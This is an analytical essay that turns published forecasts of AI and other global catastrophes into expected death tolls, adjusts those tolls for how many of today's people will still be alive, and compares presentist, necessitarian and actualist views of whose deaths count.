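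In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked four AI models a similar question, and they gave somewhat higher probabilities than the human experts. The models' median probability of an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of people was 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. Their answers also varied, ranging from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra) for 2050.

### The 2022 tournament

An older set of forecasts is more useful for estimating deaths because it includes extinction as a second threshold. From June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts took part in the Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They worked in teams, wrote down their reasons and could win prizes for persuading others. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did not materially move either side.

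In the tournament, a catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humans within five years, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left. Hadshar reports that the median superforecaster gave AI a 2.13% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100 and a 0.38% chance of causing extinction. The median AI expert gave 12% and 3%.

Let $q$ be the share of catastrophes that are extinctions. These kill practically everyone, and each of the others kills more than 10% of people but not all of them. The death fraction $f$ must then satisfy

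$$q+0.1\,(1-q)\;\le\; f\;\le\; 1.$$

For the superforecasters, $q$ is 0.38 ÷ 2.13, or about 0.18, so $f$ is at least 0.18 + 0.1 × 0.82, or 26%. For the AI experts, $q$ is 3 ÷ 12, or 0.25, so $f$ is at least 33%. Multiplying the probability of catastrophe by the whole world population would therefore overstate the deaths by a factor of at most 3.8 for the superforecasters and 3.1 for the experts. The superforecasters' answers imply between 44 and 170 million expected deaths by 2100, and the experts' imply between 312 and 960 million. These figures assume a population of 8 billion and leave out smaller disasters.

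The same calculation works for other causes:

| Forecast for 2100 | More than 10% die | Extinction | Minimum death fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, AI experts | 12% | 3% | 33% |
| AI, superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 26% |
| Nuclear weapons, superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 12% |
| Engineered pathogens, superforecasters | 0.8% | 0.01% | 11% |
| Any cause, superforecasters | 9.05% | 1% | 20% |

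Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but only a fifth as likely to kill everyone. The minimum expected tolls are close, at 37 million for nuclear weapons and 44 million for AI. Which risk would kill more people depends on the disasters between the two thresholds, which the forecasts give no information about.

The participants' arguments provide a little information about death tolls. One common reason for doubting extinction was that millions of people live in very remote places, and an AI would gain little from hunting them down. One team pointed out that the Sahara alone has about two million inhabitants. This is a good reason to lower the probability of extinction but almost no reason to lower the estimated share of people killed, because 99.97% of humanity would be dead if only those two million survived. Other participants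 expected people to defend themselves, or expected AI to improve security as well as weaken it, and those arguments do support a lower toll.

The AI experts' extinction share and Greenblatt's chance of extinction given a takeover are both 25%. To match Greenblatt's death fraction of 50% as well, the experts' other catastrophes would have to kill a third of humanity on average. But the two sets of estimates cover different events. The tournament's catastrophes include wars and epidemics that AI causes without taking over, and exclude takeovers that kill fewer than one person in ten.

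The forecasts for earlier dates imply less deadly catastrophes. The superforecasters' minimum death fraction is 11% for catastrophes by 2030 and 14% for those by 2050, while the experts' is 15% by 2030 and 30% by 2050. This may be because participants thought AI would need time to become capable of killing everyone.

All these minimums could be too high because the catastrophe question required the deaths to occur within five years, while the extinction question had no such limit. A slow extinction, for example through a loss of fertility, would count as an extinction but not as a catastrophe. If a third of the experts' 3% came from slow extinctions (an invented share), $q$ would be 2 ÷ 12, and the minimum would fall from 33% to 25%.

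### Why the medians don't strictly divide

The calculation of $q$ divides one median by another, although the median answers to two questions may come from different people. Suppose three forecasters give these invented answers:

| Forecaster | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 1% | 50% |
| B | 10% | 0.5% | 5% |
| C | 20% | 10% | 50% |
| Median | 10% | 1% | 50% |

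Dividing the medians gives an extinction share of 10%, but two of the three forecasters believe it is 50%, so the median share is 50%. Dividing medians can also overstate the share. The bounds of 26% and 33% are therefore rough guides to what each group thinks, and some members of each group disagree with them.

A better method is to calculate the share for each person and then take the median. In Wave 9, the Forecasting Research Institute did this for AI's share of all catastrophic risk, and the median expert attributed about two-thirds of the risk to AI if progress is rapid and roughly 30% if it is slow. Doing the same for extinction and catastrophe would give a proper median for $q$.

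Unlike medians, average forecasts can be divided to find $q$. Someone who trusts the three invented forecasters equally should give a catastrophe a probability of 10.7% and extinction a probability of 3.8%. Dividing the second by the first gives a $q$ of about 36%. However, a few very high answers can dominate an average.

Medians also don't show how much forecasters disagree. In a follow-up project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 and the sceptical group gave 0.12%, so a median for all 22 would be close to few of their forecasts.

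### Thresholds of a million and a billion deaths

Forecasts with a low threshold put much weaker bounds on expected deaths. In 2024, Samotsvety gave a 10% chance that AI would directly kill more than a million people in at least one of the following ten years. A million people is one in 8,000 of those alive, so 10% could mean as few as 100,000 expected deaths or as many as 800 million.

The 10% combines six very different answers: 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40%. Samotsvety took the geometric mean of the odds, which reduces the influence of the highest answers. Because expected deaths are proportional to probability, the ordinary average of 17% is the right figure for a reader who trusts all six forecasters equally.

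One forecaster estimated a 40% chance that AI will cause at least a million deaths, including deaths in wars fought with AI. The forecaster's notes put the chance of superintelligence within ten years at 40%, and the chance of a million deaths at 70% if it arrives and 20% if it does not. The total is 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2, or 40%. This calculation does not distinguish a war that kills two million people from human extinction.

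The oldest of these surveys has three thresholds. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, asked participants at a conference in Oxford about disasters before 2100:

| Median probability before 2100 | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
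| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |

When a forecast has several thresholds, the death fraction is lowest if every disaster kills as few people as its band allows, and highest if every disaster kills as many as its band allows. For AI, half of the disasters that kill at least a million people are extinctions, and the other half kill between a million and a billion. If 8 billion people are alive, the death fraction is between 50% and 56%. The same method gives 10% to 42% for engineered pandemics and 7% to 42% for nuclear wars.

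The narrow range for AI is implausible. It exists only because the medians for a billion deaths and for extinction are both 5%. Taken literally, this means that a superintelligence could not kill a billion people without killing everyone. People who are unsure tend to choose round numbers, so the equal medians may reflect that habit more than a belief about survivors. Sandberg and Bostrom advised taking the results "with a grain of salt". They left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero.

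By contrast, the medians in the 2022 tournament imply that at least three-quarters of AI catastrophes would leave survivors. The 2008 survey's death fraction is higher, even though that survey included much smaller disasters, which should normally lower the fraction.

### How reliable the forecasts are

The forecasters often knew other people's estimates before they gave their own. Tournament participants revised their forecasts in teams, and Samotsvety's members cite Metaculus in their notes, including its estimate of a 5% chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity by 2100. Agreement between forecasts is therefore only weak confirmation, because later forecasters may have started from an earlier number and adjusted it.

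The format of a question can have a similar effect. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* cited a survey of the public in which estimates of extinction risk were about six orders of magnitude lower when people answered in odds instead of percentages. Another commenter suspected that this had more to do with the examples of very unlikely events shown with the odds than with the odds themselves. An Institute employee thought that experts and superforecasters were probably less susceptible, though nobody had tested this. Even a much smaller effect would change the minimum death fraction if it changed the extinction answers more than the catastrophe answers. If the superforecasters' true belief about extinction were 0.038% instead of 0.38%, their minimum death fraction would fall from 26% to 12%.

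The choice of experts also affects the results. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended a meeting of effective altruists, many of whom worry about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, and those who stayed may have taken the risks more seriously than those who left. This may help explain why AI experts in 2022 put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 12%, while Wave 9's experts gave 5% for nearly the same event. The difference is poor evidence that the danger has fallen, because the two groups are mostly different people.

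Superforecasters have underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports results for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that could be checked by 2025. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts had given 24.6%. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts an 8.6% chance, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July.

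Superforecasters also gave only a 13% chance that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would exist by 2070. When Hadshar's sample of superforecasters assumed that such AI would arrive by then, their median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. The superforecasters' low risk figures therefore depend partly on a forecast of AI progress that now looks much too slow. But these answers concern only extinction, so they don't show whether faster progress would also raise the death fraction or merely make every kind of AI catastrophe more likely.

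The experts were less wrong about AI, but this does not show that they are right about deaths. Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and the participants with the best short-term records were neither more nor less worried about long-term risks than the rest.

Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 today, so the tournament rewarded participants for predicting each other's answers. The superforecasters who did this best gave 1.82% for an AI catastrophe and 0.088% for extinction, which lowers the minimum death fraction to 14%. The best experts gave 3% and 0.24%, for a minimum of 17%, but there were only five of them. Predicting other forecasters' answers is a different skill from predicting disasters, and superforecasters may be good at it only because many of them know each other.

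Waiting will do little to show which forecasts are more accurate. If AI causes no catastrophe by 2030, that will be consistent with both the superforecasters' 0.01% and the experts' 0.35%. Even a century without one would favour the superforecasters' 2.13% over the experts' 12% by a factor of only 0.98 ÷ 0.88, or about 1.1. The death fraction is harder still to check, because years without a catastrophe provide no direct evidence about how many people one would kill.

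## How many of today's people would still be alive

Most people alive today will have died by 2100 even if no catastrophe happens. Someone who is 30 now would be about 104. A calculation that counts only today's people therefore has to multiply the death toll of a late catastrophe by the cohort share, the share of today's people still alive when it happens.

### Finding survivors in a population projection

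For a single country, migration complicates the calculation. For the whole world it doesn't, because the only way to join the world's population is to be born. Anyone aged 24 or over in 2050 was already alive in 2026, and anyone younger wasn't. After $t$ years the cohort share is therefore

$$s(t)=\frac{\text{projected number of people aged } t \text{ and over}}{\text{number of people alive today}}.$$

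The United Nations publishes the standard projections, *World Population Prospects*, and the 2024 edition is still the latest. Visic, in *Population Projections by Country to 2100*, reproduces its totals of 8.30 billion people in mid-2026 and 9.66 billion in 2050. Liu (2024), in *How many children under 5 worldwide?*, gives the number of people under 25 in 2050 as 3.25 billion. About 0.13 billion of them will be exactly 24, which leaves 3.12 billion born after mid-2026. The cohort share for 2050 is then

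$$\frac{9.66-3.12}{8.30}\approx 0.79.$$

The 2030 figure is calculated the same way. The Population Institute (2025) puts growth at about 70 million people a year, so the total reaches 8.58 billion in 2030. About 520 million of them will be under 4, and the rest make up 97% of today's population. For 2040, a smooth curve through the UN totals gives 9.19 billion people. Liu's figure for children under 15 is almost the same in 2030 and 2050, which suggests that about 1.83 billion people will be under 14 in 2040 and that 89% of today's people will still be alive.

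The later dates need more guesswork. Pew Research Center's *5 facts about how the world's population is expected to change* gives 2.4 billion people aged 65 or over in 2100. Today's people will all be at least 74 by then, so at most 29% of them can still be alive. The true share is lower, because the 2.4 billion includes people aged 65 to 73, who aren't born yet. About 129 million children a year will join the population in the next few years. If 80% to 90% of them live to 2100, they will make up about a billion of the total. That leaves about 1.4 billion of today's people, or about 17%.

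Everyone alive today will be at least 49 in 2075. Asianet Newsable reports that the number of people aged 65 or over will pass 2.2 billion by the late 2070s, so it should be slightly lower in 2075. Today's 2.1 billion children under 16 will then be between 49 and 64. If nine in ten of them survive, the total is a little over 4 billion, or 49% of today's people. An older UN projection gives the same answer. *World Population Prospects 2019* (2019) projects 10.58 billion people in 2075 with a median age of 39.2, so 5.29 billion will be older than that. Subtracting the roughly 1.2 billion between 39.2 and 49 leaves 4.1 billion.

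| Year | Today's people still alive | Share of people then alive who were born before mid-2026 | Survivors' average remaining years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 100% | 100% | 47 |
| 2030 | 97% | 94% | 45 |
| 2040 | 89% | 80% | 38 |
| 2050 | 79% | 68% | 33 |
| 2075 | 49% | 40% | 20 |
| 2100 | 17% | 14% | 9 |

The figures for 2030 to 2050 should be within about a percentage point of the UN's projection, but those for 2075 and 2100 could be off by two or three points.

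If a catastrophe killed everyone in 2050, it would kill 79% of today's people, and they would make up 68% of the dead. The other 3.1 billion victims would have been born after mid-2026. Whether their deaths should count is a question for population ethics.

The share of today's people still alive in a future year is more certain than that year's total population, because it doesn't depend on how many children people have. The UN's low-fertility and high-fertility scenarios for 2100 give populations of 6.99 billion and 14.40 billion, according to Visic. Today's people would number about 1.4 billion in both scenarios, which is 20% of the population in the first and 10% in the second.

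### Where the remaining years come from

The last column follows from the cohort shares. Between 2026 and 2030 the share falls from 100% to 97%, so on average 98.5% of today's people are alive during those four years, and the average person lives 0.985 × 4, or 3.9, of them. Doing the same for each later period gives

$$3.9+9.3+8.4+16.0+8.3+1.5\approx 47\text{ years}.$$

The 1.5 at the end is for the years after 2100. It is based on a guess that survivors, most of whom will be in their late seventies or eighties, will have nine years left on average. Using seven or eleven instead changes the total by only about four months. The figure for a later year is the sum for the periods that remain, divided by the cohort share for that year.

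Other writers have used lower figures for the present. Bostrom gets 40 years by subtracting the world's median age, a little over 30, from a life expectancy at birth of about 73, and rounding. In *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, Lewis gets 32.5 from a similar subtraction. Both are too low because people who have survived childhood can expect to live past the life expectancy at birth, and because the UN expects death rates to keep falling. Lewis's mean age of 38 was also too high. The age table reproduced in Visic's *Population Pyramids for the World and 195 Countries* implies a mean of about 34 even now.

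These figures assume that medicine improves at roughly its past rate. If AI transformed medicine well before a catastrophe, far more of today's people would still be alive when it happened. For example, if everyone's risk of death fell in 2040 to the level Bostrom imagines, with a life expectancy of 1,400 years, about 85% of today's people would be alive in 2100, instead of 17%.

Today's people will also be older than everyone else, so a catastrophe that doesn't kill everyone may kill them at a different rate. Suppose a pandemic in 2075 kills 20% of people aged 49 or over and 5% of younger people (both invented figures). It would kill about 11% of humanity but 20% of those still living from 2026. Multiplying the total death toll by the share of humanity that was alive in 2026 would miss nearly half of the deaths among today's people.

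### The shortcut of a constant death rate

It is simpler to assume that the same fraction of people dies every year. Bostrom does this in the models that ask how long to wait before launching a superintelligence. With an average of 40 years left, the rate is 1 in 40 a year, and the cohort share is

$$s(t)=e^{-t/40}.$$

The shortcut implies that 78% of today's people would still be alive after ten years, compared with about 92% in the UN-based figures, so it nearly triples the estimated deaths in the first decade. For the first year it gives 208 million deaths, more than three times the actual figure of about 62 million.

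A constant death rate gives the wrong number of survivors because it assumes that a child and a 90-year-old run the same risk of dying. Most people alive today are young. The median age is 31.1, and only 10.6% of people are 65 or over, according to Visic. Few people alive today will therefore die in the next ten years, and most will die several decades from now.

| Year | Still alive, UN-based | Life-years still to come, UN-based | Both, at a constant 1 in 40 |
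|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 97% | 92% | 90% |
| 2040 | 89% | 72% | 70% |
| 2050 | 79% | 54% | 55% |
| 2075 | 49% | 21% | 29% |
| 2100 | 17% | 3% | 16% |

The third column is the share of their remaining life-years that today's people would still have ahead of them. With a constant death rate, this equals the share still alive, because survivors can always expect another 40 years.

Until about 2050, the shortcut gives a good estimate of life-years, even though its estimate of survivors is badly wrong. It has too many people dying early but gives the survivors too many remaining years, and the two errors roughly cancel. By 2100 they no longer cancel, because the shortcut gets the number of survivors almost right but gives people in their eighties another 40 years each.

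Bostrom's conclusions about timing depend on how many people die during the wait. In the earlier example with a starting risk of 50%, if the UN-based survivor figures replace the constant death rate and nothing else changes, the best wait lengthens from just under nine years to about twenty, and the risk at launch falls from 32% to about 18%. The best wait is longer because at first fewer than 1% of today's people die in each year of delay, compared with 2.5% under the constant rate.

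### Americans over ten years

Shulman and Thornley make a small adjustment of this kind for the United States. They first put an American's risk of dying in a global catastrophe within ten years at 1.03%, without allowing for people who die of something else first. They then estimate that 6.45% of Americans alive in 2025 will die by 2035, because the projected population aged 10 or over in 2035 is that much smaller than the whole population in 2025.

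For a single country, this method undercounts deaths because immigrants who arrive between 2025 and 2035 replace some of the people who die. For the United States, it gives 6.45% of a population of 347 million, or 22 million deaths. But about 3 million Americans die each year, which adds up to 30 million over ten years, or nearly 9% of the population. Immigration probably explains most of the gap.

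But subtracting all of a decade's deaths removes too many people, because a catastrophe could come in any year, and on average only about half of those deaths would happen before it. The reduction should therefore be between 4% and 5%, slightly less than the one they use. Either way the risk rounds to 1%, so the adjustment hardly matters over ten years.

Children born after 2025 make up a larger share of the toll when it is counted in life-years rather than deaths. Americans have about 3.6 million babies a year, so these children will be about a tenth of the population in 2035. Each will have about 75 years left, for a total of 2.7 billion life-years, which is nearly a fifth of the 14.6 billion that Shulman and Thornley use for the whole population in 2033. If a policy prevented a catastrophe in 2035, roughly 80% of the life-years it saved would go to people who were already alive in 2025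 (or to immigrants of the same ages).

### Risks spread over a century

Many published figures give the risk for a whole century. Multiplying them by today's population overcounts deaths among people now alive, because some of them would die of other causes before the catastrophe. One calculation in the 2022 comparison of charitable causes used this method for biological risks. It assumed a 3% existential risk over the century and that $250 billion would remove a hundredth of that risk, then multiplied by 8 billion people to get 2.4 million lives saved.

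A reader objected that this overstates the benefit to present people, because over a century people who don't yet exist will gradually replace those alive today, and those who remain will have fewer years left to lose. The reader added that correcting the mistake would strengthen the comparison's argument that people may have to value future generations to make existential risk their top priority.

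The size of the correction depends on when the catastrophe is likely to happen. Let $w_k$ be the chance that it comes at date $t_k$, given that it comes at all. The average cohort share is

$$\bar{s}=\sum_k w_k\,s(t_k).$$

Today's people will live an average of 47 of the next 100 years. If the risk is the same in every year of the century, then on average 47% of them will be alive when a catastrophe happens. The 2.4 million lives saved fall to 1.1 million, and the cost per life saved roughly doubles. Life-years saved fall further, to about 30% of what the same reduction in risk would save if the whole danger came today.

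Assuming that the risk is spread evenly over time may overstate how much present people would gain from spending to reduce it. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* notes that extinction risk is plausibly lower now than it will be later in the century, when fewer of today's people will be alive. Shulman and Thornley also mention that the most dangerous period for AI could be more than a decade away, though they think better preparation may partly make up for this. As of late 2026, forecasters disagree about when the danger will come, and some expect it much sooner.

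### Two sets of dates from late 2026

Paul Christiano has warned of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. If the takeover is equally likely at any time in those three years and kills its victims at once, 99% of today's people will still be alive when it happens. The earlier estimate of 2 billion expected deaths would fall by only about 20 million, so someone who accepts these dates can ignore the cohort share.

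The death toll in present lives depends on when people die, which could be long after AI systems take control. If the deaths began ten years after the takeover, about 91% of today's people would still be alive at that point.

The four AI models that the Forecasting Research Institute questioned in September 2026 imply later dates. Treated as a single forecast, their medians put 6 percentage points of risk before 2050 and 6.3 between 2050 and 2100. With the risk spread evenly within each period, the average cohort share is 90% for the earlier one and 48.5% for the later one, so

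$$\bar{s}=\frac{6\times0.90+6.3\times0.485}{12.3}\approx 0.69.$$

The smallest toll consistent with the forecast is a tenth of humanity. If everyone alive today were still alive when the catastrophe happened, a 12.3% chance of that toll would mean 102 million expected deaths among them. Excluding those who would already have died of other causes lowers the figure to about 70 million.

The human experts in Wave 9, who answered a few months earlier, put slightly more of the risk, three-fifths, after 2050.

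| When the catastrophe might come | Average cohort share | Life-years lost, compared with the same catastrophe today |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly over the next three years | 99% | 97% |
| The AI models' dates | 69% | 49% |
| The Wave 9 experts' dates | 65% | 44% |
| Evenly over the next hundred years | 47% | 30% |

Even the most spread-out catastrophe dates reduce the number of deaths among people alive today by only a factor of about two. Estimates of the probability of a catastrophe vary by much more than that, as do estimates of the fraction of people killed across different kinds of disaster. The share of today's people still alive makes a large difference only if nearly all of the risk lies after about 2075.

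For a particular project, the weights should cover only the catastrophes it would prevent. A treaty that delays superintelligence by ten years and a vaccine stockpile that expires in ten years would prevent catastrophes at very different dates, even if their funders agree on the total risk this century. Merely postponing a catastrophe also benefits today's people, because they live longer before it. Moving an extinction from 2030 to 2040 gives them an average of 9.3 extra years each, although everyone still alive in 2040 dies.

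### When lives and life-years disagree

One hypothetical project lowers the chance of extinction in 2030 by 0.1 percentage points, and another lowers the chance of extinction in 2075 by 0.3 points.

| Project | Today's people saved, in expectation | Years each has left | Life-years saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points in 2030 | 8.1 million | 45 | 360 million |
| 0.3 points in 2075 | 12.2 million | 20 | 240 million |

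The later project saves 50% more lives than the earlier one, but the earlier one saves 50% more life-years. Measured in lives, the later project does better if it reduces risk by more than about twice as much as the earlier one. Measured in life-years, it does better only if it reduces risk by more than about 4.4 times as much. Between those two ratios, which project looks better depends on the unit.

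## Whose deaths count: three views from population ethics

A catastrophe that killed everyone in 2060 would kill about 10 billion people, of whom about 6 billion are alive today and 4 billion are not yet born. Those 4 billion pose a problem for anyone who wants to count deaths but leave out future generations. They don't exist now, but they would be alive by 2060 and the catastrophe would kill them, whereas later generations would never live at all if humanity died out.

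Population ethics is the part of moral philosophy that deals with choices about who will exist and how many. It offers at least three views on whose deaths count. *Presentism* counts only people who are alive at the time of the choice. *Necessitarianism* counts only people who will exist whichever option is chosen. *Actualism* counts everyone who exists now or in fact will exist.

### The case for each view

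The three views share a motive, which the philosopher Jan Narveson summed up by saying that we should favour making people happy but stay "neutral about making happy people". Philosophers call such views *person-affecting*. Thornley, in *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, explains their appeal with a choice between two gifts of $4,500. One would save a child from dying of malaria and give them another 70 years of life. The other would raise humanity's chance of surviving the century by one in ten quadrillion. If survival would lead to a hundred quadrillion future lives, the second gift adds ten lives in expectation, or 700 years. Adding up the years makes the second gift ten times better, yet many people think the child has the stronger claim, because the child exists and the future people may never exist.

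*Future Generations* (Arrhenius, 2000) examines the principle that one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for somebody. This principle doesn't settle whose deaths count, because it can apply to people who haven't been born yet. If Peter would have 10 units of wellbeing in one outcome and 5 in another, the principle favours the first, even if his birth is a century away. Excluding people like Peter from the count requires a further argument.

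A presentist can argue that death frustrates a person's wishes, cuts short their plans and leaves friends and relatives to mourn, and that none of this happens when someone is never conceived. Presentism is also the easiest view to apply, because it needs only today's population and an estimate of how long those people will live.

Necessitarians reply that a person's date of birth is a poor reason to ignore them, because a child who will be born next year whatever we do can be hurt by our choices as badly as we can. Parfit made the same distinction between future people, who will exist however we act, and possible people, who will exist only if we act in a certain way. Peter Singer's *Practical Ethics* describes a version called the prior existence view, which covers beings who exist before a decision or will exist independently of it. Thornley notes that Singer discusses this view without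 endorsing it.

The case for actualism is that everyone who ever suffers is an actual person, including people who exist only because of what we did. If a couple decide to have a child, strict necessitarianism leaves the child out when judging that choice, because the child's existence depended on it, whereas actualism counts the child. Parsons (2002), in *Axiological actualism*, argues that to rank two states of affairs, we should ask only how good each is for the people who actually exist. According to Gustafsson (2024), in *The Need for Merely Possible People*, the philosopher W. V. Quine liked the idea because it gives us reason to protect the environment for future people while leaving us free to limit their number. Narveson's own view also seems to be largely actualist.

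The three groups are nested. As Arrhenius points out, everyone alive now will have existed whatever we choose, and everyone who exists whatever we choose is an actual person, but neither statement is true in reverse.

### One catastrophe, five groups of people

Suppose that legislators can prevent the 2060 catastrophe by passing a law this year, and that everyone alive in 2060 dies if they don't. The law also changes where people work and whom they meet, so it affects which children they have. Suppose also that 1 billion of the 4 billion younger victims would be born whether or not the law passes. If it passes, a different 3 billion people are born in place of the rest. If humanity survives, another 20 billion people are born after 2060.

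| Who | Without the law | With the law | Presentism | Necessitarianism | Actualism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 billion people alive now and in 2060 | Die in 2060 | Live on | Count | Count | Count |
| 1 billion born before 2060 either way | Die in 2060 | Live on | Don't count | Count | Count |
| 3 billion born before 2060 only without the law | Die in 2060 | Never exist | Don't count | Don't count | Count if the law fails |
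| 3 billion born before 2060 only with the law | Never exist | Live on | Don't count | Don't count | Count if the law passes |
| 20 billion born after 2060 | Never exist | Live | Don't count | Don't count | Count if the law passes |

If the catastrophe happens, the death toll is 6 billion under presentism, 7 billion under necessitarianism and 10 billion under actualism. The last 20 billion people aren't victims under any of these views, because they would never live and so couldn't be killed.

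The number of deaths that count can also differ from the number of people the law would help. Passing the law would prevent all 10 billion deaths, but only 7 billion of the victims would be better off, because the other 3 billion would never have existed.

### Presentism and the timed bomb

Lewis gives the simplest objection to presentism in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, in a passing remark about a bomb with a 1,000-year timer. Planting the bomb surely harms the people it eventually kills. But if it kills a six-year-old, that death has no weight under presentism when we judge the decision to plant the bomb, because the child won't exist for another 994 years.

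A presentist might say that planting the bomb is still wrong, because it is reckless or because people today care about their descendants. That may be right, but neither reason makes the child's death itself the wrong, and the second would no longer apply if people today stopped caring.

Another problem with presentism is that the group it favours changes every year. In 2026 a presentist counts 6 billion deaths in the 2060 catastrophe. In 2059 the same person counts nearly 10 billion deaths in the same catastrophe, because almost all the victims are alive by then.

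A reader of Bostrom's paper on when to launch a superintelligence worried that applying its model again each year could postpone a launch forever. Suppose the best wait under the model is three years. A year later, some people have died and newborns have replaced them, so the average person alive again has 40 years left. If the best wait is still three years, and stays that way every year, the launch never happens.

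This doesn't happen in Bostrom's simplest model with waiting, because the advice depends on the remaining risk, which falls during the wait. In the earlier example, where the risk starts at 50%, the best time to launch is when it reaches 32%. Someone who reran the model after a year would find a lower risk and the same threshold, so the remaining wait would be a year shorter.

The objection is stronger when the model gives people realistic ages. Today's people would do best to launch after about twenty years, at a risk of 18%, partly because they will be older and dying faster by then. But the population twenty years from now will also include everyone born in the meantime, who are younger and risk less by waiting. If the people alive at each date die at today's rate of 62 million a year out of 8.3 billion, rerunning the model keeps postponing the launch until the risk is about 11%, some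 29 years from the start. The death rate will rise as the world's population ages, which would bring the launch forward a little. The wait grows by almost half but does end. It would go on forever only if people kept forecasting the same progress on safety and the progress never came, and such forecasts would mislead people with any view of ethics.

### The non-identity problem

A difficulty for necessitarianism is determining who will exist whatever we do. Each of us grew from a particular egg and sperm, and conception at a slightly different moment would have produced somebody else. Pummer, in *The Worseness of Nonexistence*, imagines a woman called Lucy who would have existed only if her parents had had sex in a highly specific way at 11:39 p.m. on 19 June 2016. Parfit asked how many of us could truly say that we would have been born even if nobody had invented railways and cars.

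Choices that affect when people conceive also affect who is born. Parfit called the puzzle this creates the *non-identity problem*. If a policy leads to worse lives for future people who would never have existed without it, it is hard to say whom the policy has harmed. *Human Rights, Harm, and Climate Change Mitigation* (2016) asks whether people living with the results of high emissions can complain on their own behalf about earlier policies, if different policies would have led to different people being born.

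How much this shrinks the necessitarian group depends on how quickly a law's effects spread. About 130 million children are born each year, or 4.4 billion between now and 2060. The law can't change who is born in roughly the first nine months, because those children have already been conceived. After that, suppose the proportion of births the law leaves unchanged falls by a fixed share each year. The shares below are invented.

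| Share of remaining births changed each year | People born before 2060 with or without the law |
|---|---|
| 1% | 3.8 billion |
| 15% | 0.9 billion |
| 50% | 0.3 billion |

For a large AI policy, the fastest of these rates seems the most realistic, and it may still be too slow. A law that changes millions of jobs also changes when people get home, whom they marry and when they try for a baby. Even people whose jobs stay the same may stay up a few minutes later to read about it. Each different child then affects other people's lives. If all conceptions were different after one year, only about 230 million people would be born with or without the policy. The necessitarian toll in the 2060 example would then be about 6.2 billion, only slightly more than the presentist toll.

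Lewis writes that necessitarianism would count everyone who dies in an extinction a hundred years from now. That holds only if the same people would be alive then whatever we choose, which is very unlikely if the choice is a major policy. Even burying the bomb changes what the planter does that day, and over a thousand years that small change could affect who is born in every family on Earth. Strictly applied, necessitarianism therefore ignores the six-year-old too.

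### Actualism and verdicts that change with the choice

An actualist can easily count the dead after a catastrophe but has difficulty beforehand, because who will exist depends on the choice the actualist is making. Caspar Hare, in "Voices From Another World" (2007), distinguishes two responses. *Strong actualism* judges all the options by the interests of the people who in fact exist or will exist. *Weak actualism* judges each option by the interests of the people who would exist if someone chose it.

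Spencer's *The Procreative Asymmetry and the Impossibility of Elusive Permission* tests these views with imaginary people. Under strong actualism, creating Misery, whose life would be wretched, is wrong only if we do it. If we don't, Misery isn't an actual person, so creating Misery would have been permissible. If we must create either Misery or Equalmisery, whose life would be just as bad, only the one we create counts, so we should have created the other. Spencer quotes Hare, who describes someone facing this choice as "weakly fated to do what you ought not to do".

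Catastrophes can produce the opposite result, in which whichever choice is made turns out to be right. Suppose the date is 2150 instead of 2060, so that almost nobody alive today will be left. Suppose also that the law leaves today's people slightly worse off, that it changes the identity of everyone born later, and that a good life is better for someone than never living. If legislators pass the law, the people who exist because of it count, and they gain their whole lives, so passing it was right. If legislators reject it, the people who count are today's, who avoid the burden, and the later victims, who would never have existed had the law passed. Rejecting it was better for all of them, so that was right too. The result is worse without the assumption that a good life is better than none, because the later people then neither gain nor lose from the law, and the small burden on today's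 people decides against it.

Weak actualism avoids the trouble with Misery, because creating Misery would be bad for Misery whenever it happened. But Roberts (2017), in *Modal Ethics*, argues that the view fails in another case. Suppose we can create only A, with 10 units of wellbeing, or create both A and B, with either 11 for A and 1 for B or 5 for each. If only A counts when we judge creating A alone, then creating A alone is wrong, since A could have had 11. But A gets the extra unit only if we leave B with 1 when B could have had 5. Roberts concludes that B's interests matter even if B never exists. Spencer answers that the case depends partly on the separate consideration of equality.

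Spencer's own proposal, *stable actualism*, usually permits an option only if it would still be best once someone had chosen it. This rules out creating Misery and keeps the attractive view that we do nothing wrong by not creating a happy person. But it doesn't change the 2150 case, because each choice there would still be best once legislators had made it.

Gustafsson found a newer problem for strong actualism, in which it recommends something worse for everyone it counts. The case has two steps:

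- You can stop now, in which case only Alice will ever exist, with a wellbeing of 3.
- If you continue, Bob will exist too, and you will choose between 2 for Alice with 5 for Bob, and 4 for Alice with 1 for Bob.

If you continue, both people are actual by the time of the later choice, so a utilitarian picks the larger total, 7 instead of 5, and Alice gets 2. You foresee this, so you stop, because Alice is then the only actual person and getting 3 is better for her than getting 2. But she would have got 4 if you had continued and then favoured her.

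Gustafsson shows that choosing the whole plan at the start, instead of predicting your later choice, doesn't avoid the problem here. The best plan for Alice is to continue and then favour her, but once you have continued, actualism tells you to favour Bob. Alice would end up with 2, less than if you had stopped.

### Thornley's dilemma

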